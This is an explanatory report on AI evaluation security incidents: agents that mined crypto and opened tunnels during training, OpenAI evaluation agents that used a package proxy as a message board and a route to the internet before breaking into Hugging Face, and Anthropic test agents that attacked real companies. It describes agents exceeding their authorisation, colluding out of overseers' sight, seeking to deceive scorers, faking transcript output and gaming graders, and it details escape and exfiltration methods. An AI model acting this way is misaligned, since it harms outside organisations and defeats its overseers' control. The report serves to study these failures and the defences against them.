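Even a platform with no network access can leak test data through the results it returns to entrants. Submitted code needs the test questions but not the answers, so organisers can keep the answers with the scorer, outside the sandbox. The questions may still leak if the platform shows entrants whatever their program printed. To reduce this risk, organisers can withhold the output of runs on hidden data and report only a broad type of error, but honest entrants then have to guess why a program that worked on their own machines has failed.

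Scores leak information about the answer key even when the sandbox is perfect. If a platform reports the exact number of correct answers on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an entrant can change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and recover the whole key in about 1,000 submissions. Cleverer methods need fewer, but none is guaranteed to recover the whole key in fewer than about 100, because each score has 1,001 possible values and so gives at most about 10 bits of information, while the key contains up to 1,000 bits. At five submissions a day, 100 submissions take 20 days, or two days with ten accounts.

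An entrant can also score higher without trying to reconstruct anything. The best of 200 sets of random guesses on this test will typically score about 54%, although each set's expected score is 50%. Choosing the best of many slightly different models has the same effect on a smaller scale.

The best-known case of using multiple accounts to get around a submission limit involved ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In 2015 its organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. The organisers barred the team for a year.

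Rounding makes each score less informative. If the platform reports whole percentages, changing one answer in 1,000 usually leaves the score unchanged, though the theoretical minimum number of submissions needed to recover the answers rises only from about 100 to about 150. Rounding also hides half-point improvements from honest entrants. Kaggle usually counters probing by splitting the test data. It shows entrants a score on one part during the competition and bases the final ranking on the other. Entrants who tuned their models to the visible part often drop in the final ranking, as do some who were just unlucky.

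In 2015, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed another rule, called the Ladder. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Someone probing for answers learns very little from most attempts, but an honest entrant also can't tell whether the latest change made the model slightly better or much worse.

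## ROME: cryptomining by an agent in training

In December 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported cryptomining that it said no one had asked for, whereas Automated Libra's miners had needed people to write the scripts and register the accounts. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), introduces a coding agent called ROME. Its section on training data describes an agent that mined cryptocurrency on the team's GPUs and opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside computer.

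The passage drew little attention until March 2026, when Alexander Long, founder of the AI research firm Pluralis, quoted it on X. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), neither Alibaba nor lead author Weixun Wang immediately responded to a request for comment. Nearly everything outsiders know about the incident comes from two paragraphs of a long technical paper, so their exact wording matters.

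### How the team trained ROME

ROME is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it solved about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The team first trained it on examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. Each round of reinforcement learning has three stages.

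1. *Rollout.* A system called ROCK starts a sandbox for a task, often a piece of software to repair. The model issues a command, receives the output and carries on until the attempt ends.
2. *Reward.* The system uploads test files that the agent has not seen and runs them. The attempt earns a positive reward only if it passes every test.
3. *Training.* A second system, ROLL, uses the attempts and their rewards to adjust the model's parameters, and the updated model starts the next round.

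Without the third stage, this is an ordinary agent evaluation. ROCK is used for both training and evaluation, and it runs benchmarks such as SWE-bench through the same interface as the training tasks, so a weak default setting in ROCK could affect both. Training is more exposed in some ways because it repeats tasks many times, in up to tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and needs a large pool of GPUs, which are what a miner wants most.

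ROCK also has a mode in which the agent's own software runs inside the sandbox and sends requests to the model through a proxy. Unlike an Inspect sandbox, a sandbox in this mode therefore needs at least one route out. There is no evidence that the agent misused this route. ROCK has a component that is supposed to enforce network rules for each sandbox, but Wang and colleagues do not explain how the traffic got past it.

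### From a firewall alert to the agent's commands

The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptomining.

The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, caused by either a wrong setting for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times in several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the model's logs for these episodes, the agent had issued the commands that led to the traffic.

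With so many sandboxes running, some agent is executing code at almost any moment, so a match in timing alone would prove little. The logs are much better evidence and the one thing an outsider would need to see, but the team has not published them.

### Why rules on incoming traffic did not help

In what the team calls the most striking instance, the agent set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer. Firewalls commonly block connections opened from outside but let the machines inside open connections outward, because those machines have to fetch packages and web pages. In a reverse tunnel, a machine inside opens the connection, and whoever controls the computer at the other end can then use the same connection to reach back in. Because the connection is outgoing, the firewall's rules on incoming connections don't apply.

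An allowlist for outgoing traffic would have stopped the tunnel if it had been enforced outside the sandbox and had not included the unknown computer. It would also have stopped the mining by cutting the miner off from the currency's network. Blocking only SSH's usual port would be weaker, because a tunnel can use a different port.

The firewall evidently detected at least some of this traffic, but the agent "established and used" the tunnel, so detection didn't prevent it.

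### What the paper leaves out

The team reports that the traffic occurred and that the agent's commands led to it. It does not report

- how long the mining lasted, how many GPUs it used, which currency it was for or whether it earned anything
- how many of the training episodes were affected
- what tasks the agent was working on at the time
- who controlled the computer at the other end of the tunnel, and what passed through it
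- any of the agent's commands or written reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the agent escaped from its sandbox. Axios reported an escape in its headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and the team describes the behaviour as "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". But neither mining nor an outgoing connection requires an escape, so loose settings could also explain the incident. sfv complained about this lack of clarity in *sfv's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

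The paper is also ambiguous about which model the agent was. Journalists wrote that it was ROME, but in the passage itself the team writes only of "the agent". A reader in another LessWrong thread, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, noticed that the passage is in the part of the paper about preparing data, before the part about training. The team used several stronger models to produce example runs for ROME to learn from, so one of them could have been responsible. But the team mentions reinforcement learning repeatedly and matched the alerts to its records of that stage, so an earlier version of ROME seems more likely.

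### A side effect of training, or a plan to get rich?

Wang and colleagues call the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). The phrase is hard to interpret because an instrumental action is normally a means to a goal, while a side effect serves no goal.

The side-effect reading can be made concrete with the team's own training method. It splits an attempt into chunks, each ending in a tool call, and gives each chunk a share of the final reward:

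G = γ^Δ × R

R is the reward for the whole attempt, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a number no greater than 1. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a successful attempt earns a reward of 1. A command ten chunks before the end then receives a credit of 0.95^10, or about 0.6, whether or not it contributed to the success. If the agent opened a tunnel at that point and later passed the tests, training would make tunnels a little more likely. The reward as described contains no penalty for contacting outside machines.

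This could preserve a useless habit, or strengthen it by chance. It doesn't explain why the agent first tried mining, since reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does occasionally. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that the idea may have come from the training data. That is plausible, because the data included code from about a million GitHub projects, and miners and tunnelling tools are common enough in public code. The team doesn't report how often the violations occurred before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison they would need to show that it was the cause.

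Some journalists went further and attributed a motive to the agent. The Block wrote that it apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that a powerful AI would seek things like resources and access because they are useful for almost any final goal. But they were of no use here, since coins don't help anyone pass a unit test and mining on the training GPUs takes computing power away from the training. The team writes that the task didn't require any of this. An agent can pursue a bad plan, but only its written reasoning could show that it had one, and nobody outside the team has seen that reasoning.

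### What doubters proposed

A commenter replying to sfv suggested a more mundane explanation, that the agent installed a malicious software package. The commenter noted that a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker who wants to look around and mine. A malicious package explains the combination of tunnel, internal probing and mining better than any theory about the agent's goals. It also fits the irregular timing, because only some tasks would call for the package. The team's statement that the agent initiated the commands that "led to" the traffic doesn't rule this out, since installing a package is such a command. The published logs would settle the matter if they showed whether the agent wrote the tunnel command itself. The address that received the miner's earnings might also settle it, if it belonged to a known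 criminal.

Others suspected that an employee had mined on company machines, that an outsider had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, or that the story was invented. There is no direct evidence for any of these. Two commenters disagreed about whether competent researchers could miss an intruder in their own logs. Someone also ran the paper through an AI-text detector, which classed most of it as human-written but this passage as machine-written. Even if the detector is right, the team could have used a model to polish an account of real events.

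A reader of the LessWrong thread presented a post on X as Alibaba's follow-up. According to the post, the model's task was a security audit that involved investigating abnormal CPU usage on a server, and it simulated a cryptominer to create a suspicious process. This account conflicts with the paper's on almost every point.

| | Paper | Post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Task | not stated | audit of a server's abnormal CPU usage |
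| Occurrences | intermittent, in several runs | apparently one |
| Mining | on GPUs meant for training | simulated |
| Contact with the outside | tunnel to an external address | none, in an isolated sandbox |
| Detection | cloud firewall, at first taken for an ordinary incident | safety monitoring, immediately |

If the post is genuine, it gives the simplest explanation of the mining. Hidden miners are a common cause of unexplained server load, so an audit task could easily lead an agent to the idea of one, even though no prompt had asked for mining. But the post does not explain the tunnel or the repeated alerts, and the two versions cannot both be complete. The explanation with the least support is that the agent wanted money.

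### Which remedies would also stop a person

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues describe adding training data. They sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They then built ordinary tasks with traps in the prompt, the project's files (such as a malicious file or a vulnerable package) or the description of a tool. In one task, the agent edits code and is subtly pushed to change protected system files as a shortcut. For these tasks, the team produced "golden" attempts that avoid the unsafe action and used them in later training. The team did not publish a measurement of whether the violations became rarer.

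ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) adds that the team filtered unsafe attempts out of training and hardened the sandboxes, and Axios also mentions tighter restrictions. The passage on the incident describes no change to the sandboxes or the firewall, so it is impossible to tell what the hardening involved.

Better training data can't stop a human attacker who has already got in, because the attacker's commands don't come from the model. It might help a little before the break-in, if the agent learns not to install a suspicious package. Strict limits on a sandbox's outgoing traffic work the same way whether an agent, a package or a person is running the commands. Leaving GPUs out of sandboxes that don't need them does too, as long as nobody gets from the sandbox to the host. This is a good reason to fix the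 sandbox first, particularly when the cause is in dispute.

The team compared alerts with tool calls only after the violations had recurred, but this comparison could also run automatically. If an alert coincides with an agent's command, the likely cause is the agent or something it installed, and operators can stop that sandbox at once. An alert with no matching command suggests an intruder, so the response has to cover the whole network.

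## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected something on the company's research network probing other machines for open connections. The staff on call traced the activity to a running agent evaluation, whereas ROME's trainers had needed repeated alerts to make that kind of link. The OpenAI staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later, agents taking the same benchmark broke into Hugging Face.

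Much more evidence is public about this incident than about ROME. In August OpenAI released a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they studied and could redact non-public information. There was far too much text for them to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

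### One container per agent, one shared package proxy

The benchmark was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives real software with a known vulnerability and must build an attack that exploits it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called the flag, as in a CTF task. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do.

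OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in early July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with separate network controls that blocked direct internet access. Agents got software packages through a package proxy, OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory. Many research workloads logged in to this proxy with the same credential. Some could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache, which had its own rules for what they could fetch.

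### An allowlist checks only the first connection

An allowlist that permits only a package proxy can still leave a route to the internet, because the proxy needs internet access to fetch packages from public servers. If an agent can make the proxy request an address the agent chooses, the agent can reach the internet through the proxy even though its sandbox has no direct access. Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery.

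Two sandboxes can exchange messages without a network connection between them if both can write files to the same service and read each other's. An agent that takes control of that service also gains its credentials and connections. A sandbox's transitive reach is everything that its allowed services can reach, except where those services reliably refuse to act for the sandbox.

An evaluator can work this out on paper by listing the services a sandbox may contact, then everything those services may contact, and so on until the list stops growing. An OpenAI container without WebCache could contact one internal service, which could contact the public internet.

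A safer package proxy splits the work between two machines. One downloads approved packages from the internet. The other has no internet connection, serves packages to the sandboxes and accepts no files from them. An agent that takes over the second machine still can't reach the internet unless it can also attack the first.

### From a missing file to administrator access

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the proxy fetch the files and failed, but left a file on the proxy in the process. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, deliberately left a note there for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

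Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. The agents could leave notes without exploiting a software flaw because the shared credential allowed them to write files.

By 26 May, agents had made the proxy fetch outside addresses for them. That same day, agents that had WebCache found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face Spaces. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Around this time, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

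According to Willison's (2026) summary of OpenAI's conference talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on 11 June, and that model could read what earlier agents had left on the proxy. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how the proxy renewed login tokens. The proxy accepted a forged token and returned a genuine one with administrator rights. The agents then installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the proxy.

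The alert came the next day. OpenAI says its responders linked the probing to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the proxy as a message board and a way into the network. The run continued, and on 4 July the volume of agent activity made the proxy unavailable. Responders found the unauthorised administrator account and the plug-ins only after that.

They took the proxy offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. The replacement proxy started empty, so the message board was lost. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of agents communicating with each other.

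Clearing the proxy removed the messages, but the research model had already trained in an environment with the board and the route to the internet. Its agents could try the same things again without finding the old messages.

### A new way out, 8 to 10 July

An agent reached a public website through the replacement proxy just after midnight on 8 July, when the proxy had been running for about 47 hours. Later that day, agents found that they could create folders on the proxy without logging in, and they wrote messages in the folder names.

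Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible. The vulnerability it had to use produced output that the rest of the program discarded. After seven hours of exploring, the agent posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents were on the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work among themselves, reserved shared equipment and eventually signed some messages cryptographically, after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

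On 9 July two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then connected through the proxy, which was exempt from the block.

The proxy could fetch only certain things, so the agents looked for a better place to work from and found an unrelated customer's application on Modal, the sandbox provider. The application ran CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and anyone on the internet could use it without logging in. The agents took administrator control of the customer's container and used it from then on to run scripts and send requests. Modal says its own isolation held, and nothing in the accounts contradicts this.

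The agents also found a password in an archive of leaked text. It was for a user's account at a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents kept tools and stolen credentials in that account. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where the other agents could use them.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

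Hugging Face previews the datasets that people upload, so its servers open files from strangers. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited this. When a Hugging Face worker (a machine that processes datasets) opened the file, the worker returned some of its own files, including passwords for Hugging Face's systems. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw, a template injection, in which a server executes text that it should treat as data. This let them run their own commands on the workers.

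Hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 took part overall. OpenAI reports that agents

- ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers and gained administrator rights on at least one of the underlying machines
- obtained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and created a container with access to its host in another
- took credentials for cloud accounts, code storage, the company's messaging system and its virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access
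- downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. They also changed a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion in the product, but nobody merged it.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions in a technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some records of search queries. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts the actions by day, with 7,677 on 11 July.

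The attack slowed before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but they suspect an outside process killed the agents. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Exfiltration through public services

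Agents copied much of the stolen data out through Hugging Face's public repositories. In one case they downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. The program they had installed on the workers also read its commands from a public dataset and wrote its results there, so the workers never connected to the agents directly.

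Filtering network destinations is a poor defence here because Hugging Face workers routinely exchange data with Hugging Face repositories, and research sandboxes routinely download public datasets. A proxy like METR's, which blocks nearly all uploads, would have made it harder for a sandbox to post commands, but it would not have stopped an agent from downloading data that a hijacked worker had already published. Hugging Face was better placed to prevent this by denying its workers write access to public repositories.

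Agents also combined two tools for web developers, one that returns test pages and one that takes screenshots. They had the screenshot service open a page that requested data from elsewhere, then read the response from the image. A filter that searches text for passwords would miss one shown in an image.

The table lists the shared services and, for each, a control that would have prevented or limited the misuse.

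| Service | Intended use | Use by the agents | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | supplying software | message board, internet access, running code | no internet connection, no writing by sandboxes |
| WebCache (in May) | reading web pages | changing repositories with strangers' tokens | refusing requests that write or carry a login |
| CyberGym application on Modal | a customer's benchmark | relay and base for the attack | requiring a login |
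| Public Hugging Face datasets | sharing data | sending commands, publishing stolen data | no public writing by workers |
| Account at Organization 1 | a user's software images | storing tools and credentials | cancelling the leaked password |
| Screenshot and test-page services | web development | carrying requests and answers | no outside access for sandboxes |

OpenAI could have applied only the first two and the last, because the others were up to people who did not know an evaluation was running.

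### The attack on OpenAI's own machines

Agents also attacked OpenAI, which says this was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. From 9 July, some of them tried to replace the target programs in their own tasks. They tricked the proxy into storing an altered container image under the name of a genuine CyberGym image, so that a target restarted from that image would run the agents' code. OpenAI found no sign that any workload used the altered image.

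On 13 July agents exploited another zero-day in the proxy, a flaw then unknown to its maker, and stole the proxy's key for signing administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found that key and code for using it, which the earlier attack had left in a part of the proxy that anyone could read. They used these to become administrators.

On the same day, agents in a separate run noticed that the proxy's host machine ran a Linux version with a recently published flaw. They adapted a public exploit to escape the proxy's container through the shared kernel and took over the host. During that day's attacks, agents also gained control of a cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud secret store. An up-to-date kernel would have stopped the escape, although the agents had already shown that they could find new flaws in the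 proxy.

Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for its repaired version credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose model was responsible.

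OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by the proxy's accounts, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's proxy in its investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

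More than nine days had passed since the first breach of a Hugging Face worker. OpenAI later reported that agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Tasks nobody could solve

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in many attempts at OpenAI. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

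OpenAI concludes that the hard tasks led agents to probe their sandboxes. That fits the transcripts, in which agents often decided that their task was impossible before they turned to the proxy. But an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so it has less time to come across a message board. The factor of 47 probably reflects both effects.

A task that nobody has solved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that the intended vulnerability cannot work in roughly 30 to 40% of tasks, or at least 269. If that estimate is right, models have also passed dozens of tasks that have no legitimate solution, presumably by another route. Evaluators who remove only the tasks that nobody has passed would leave those in.

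OpenAI also compared agents by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may think before it finishes. Agents with higher settings joined the message board more often. Since OpenAI assigned the setting, this is better evidence of cause than the pattern for difficult tasks. But the extra effort may only have given agents more time to find the board. If each agent had a constant 1% chance of finding it in each hour, about 10% would find it within ten hours and 63% within a hundred, with no change in behaviour. OpenAI may be right that persistence pushes agents towards forbidden methods, but the share joining would rise with running time either way.

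### What training had rewarded

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to write files to where the original was stored, used this to access the library, and submitted an exact copy. The grader gave it full credit. In another task, the agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, which the website's controls did not allow. The agent discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take over the machine and change the time, and again received a reward.

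OpenAI reviewed the models' past reasoning and found that they probed the surrounding system more often as one of the training runs that produced the research model went on. Agents sent each other forbidden messages about as often at the end as at the start, but the serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for ROME, whose trainers blamed reinforcement learning without publishing any rates. But it does not show how much training contributed to the July attack, because OpenAI has not released a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

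### The agents already had the flags

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues disagree that this was the main motive. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and one of them confirmed the method against a real target. The agents could then produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything.

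The agents held back from submitting the flags because they had wrongly concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and many hoped that Hugging Face held information about it.

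An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. An AI model did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it in detail. They also say the two motives are hard to separate, since an old transcript can show both. Still, stronger protection for an answer key would probably not have removed the incentive.

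Some agents took risks that could only benefit other agents. A few set traps to learn about the scorer, which would send information to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. Others agreed to crash their own targets to see whether an altered version would load.

The transcripts are not fully reliable, because agents found a way to display one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false output of this kind. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is consistent with the false output in the transcripts only if graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received, and OpenAI does not explain this. An evaluator should record commands outside the sandbox, where an agent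 can't rewrite them.

### Remedies

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, required a microVM for every workload in its research sandboxes, and denied all of them outbound network access. It cut off the proxy and then removed it. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

The microVMs address the weakest part of the old design only indirectly. They make it harder for an agent to take over the machine around its sandbox, but the agents reached the internet by sending requests to a proxy they were allowed to use, and they could have done the same from inside a microVM. Removing the proxy and closing the network dealt with that route, but agents can no longer install packages freely.

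For the longer term, OpenAI promises two independent layers of network control and a ban on direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work. Some of that work may still use a service that supplies stored web content. This is sensible if the service only ever returns stored copies, but it is a shared service, as the proxy was, and OpenAI will have to check what it can reach as carefully as it should have checked the proxy.

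OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test favors the monitor, because its designers knew in hindsight what to look for. An alert also did reach people on 27 June, and they let the run continue even though they understood roughly what was happening. The more useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations when nobody responds to an alert.

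Prompting may also improve the models' conduct. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public coding agent, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary tests, attacks on infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. Among tens of thousands of agents, a few could still attempt such attacks.

### Sandbox, conduct or oversight

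Security specialists mostly blamed the sandbox at first. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such a test should run in an environment with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, called OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". His colleague Jessica Ji suggested to CNN that companies might have to send engineers to a data centre to run dangerous tests on site (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*).

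Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, emphasised the models' behaviour in the same article, saying that models consider the consequences of their actions only if someone trains them to. OpenAI has moved towards this view. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and now attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

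The transcripts support the charge against the models. The agents' instructions were to use one particular vulnerability, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds before they joined the attack. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. A few held back, including one that called the attack malicious. The hacking benchmark is not solely to blame, because the first attack on the proxy came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet.

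A third view, which thezvi argues in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, is that OpenAI knew its models often escaped from sandboxes but was not looking, and should have noticed much sooner. He wrote before the technical report appeared, and the report's account of May and June strengthens his case. OpenAI calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But all of these except the most persistent model were present by mid-May, and a team had seen the message board by the end of that month.

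The sandbox and the oversight matter more than the model's conduct for containing an evaluation. Evaluators run these tests partly because they don't know how a model will behave, so containment can't depend on it behaving well. A network with no route out would have protected Hugging Face from these agents whatever their motives. Conduct matters more once customers use a model, since their agents need the internet and often hold real passwords. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that experts saw a combination of gaps in security, monitoring and alignment. Stopping the run on 27 June would not have repaired the proxy's other flaws, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to look for them before launching the July agents.

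## Tests that reached real organisations over an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its models had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been closed. It began searching old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by 24 July had found three break-ins at real organisations. The connection was already open, so the agents had not needed to defeat any control. On 28 July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in one of their tests were attacking strangers over internet access the institute had deliberately provided.

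### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. Six runs contained break-ins, all during capture-the-flag (CTF) tests built by Irregular, a security-testing firm that AI developers hire to assess models before release. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

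Irregular invented a company for the agent to attack, but its name matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Mythos 5 found a document in the simulated company that told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company's machines would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to find money for a phone number before it came across a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which checked new packages for malware. The model used credentials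 from the scanner to get further into the security company's systems.

When an internal research model could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped after finding that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's earlier search had also missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. These included a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, so Irregular's tests had been reaching the internet, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

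Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's original six runs amount to a rate of about one in 23,500. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to attack a real company when it can, because both presumably include many runs in which the agent had no open connection or solved the task as intended.

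### How the models explained what they found

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its encrypted connections and took the year 2026 on the machines as a sign of staging. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. It stopped once it decided that the internet was real.

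In July, Anthropic cautiously took it as progress that only the newest model had stopped by itself. It also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. In September, Anthropic retracted much of this in a published reassessment. Its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence they saw, and checked whether they acted differently.

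The research model went on attacking in most of these reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the most informative test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history, and were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. The evidence was therefore good enough to identify a real system, and something about being in the middle of the task led the model to misread it.

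Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Irregular instead argues that the shared-name incident shows nothing notable about any model, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could have hacked it. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but it does little to explain why they kept going.

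### OpenAI, Meta and a Chinese model

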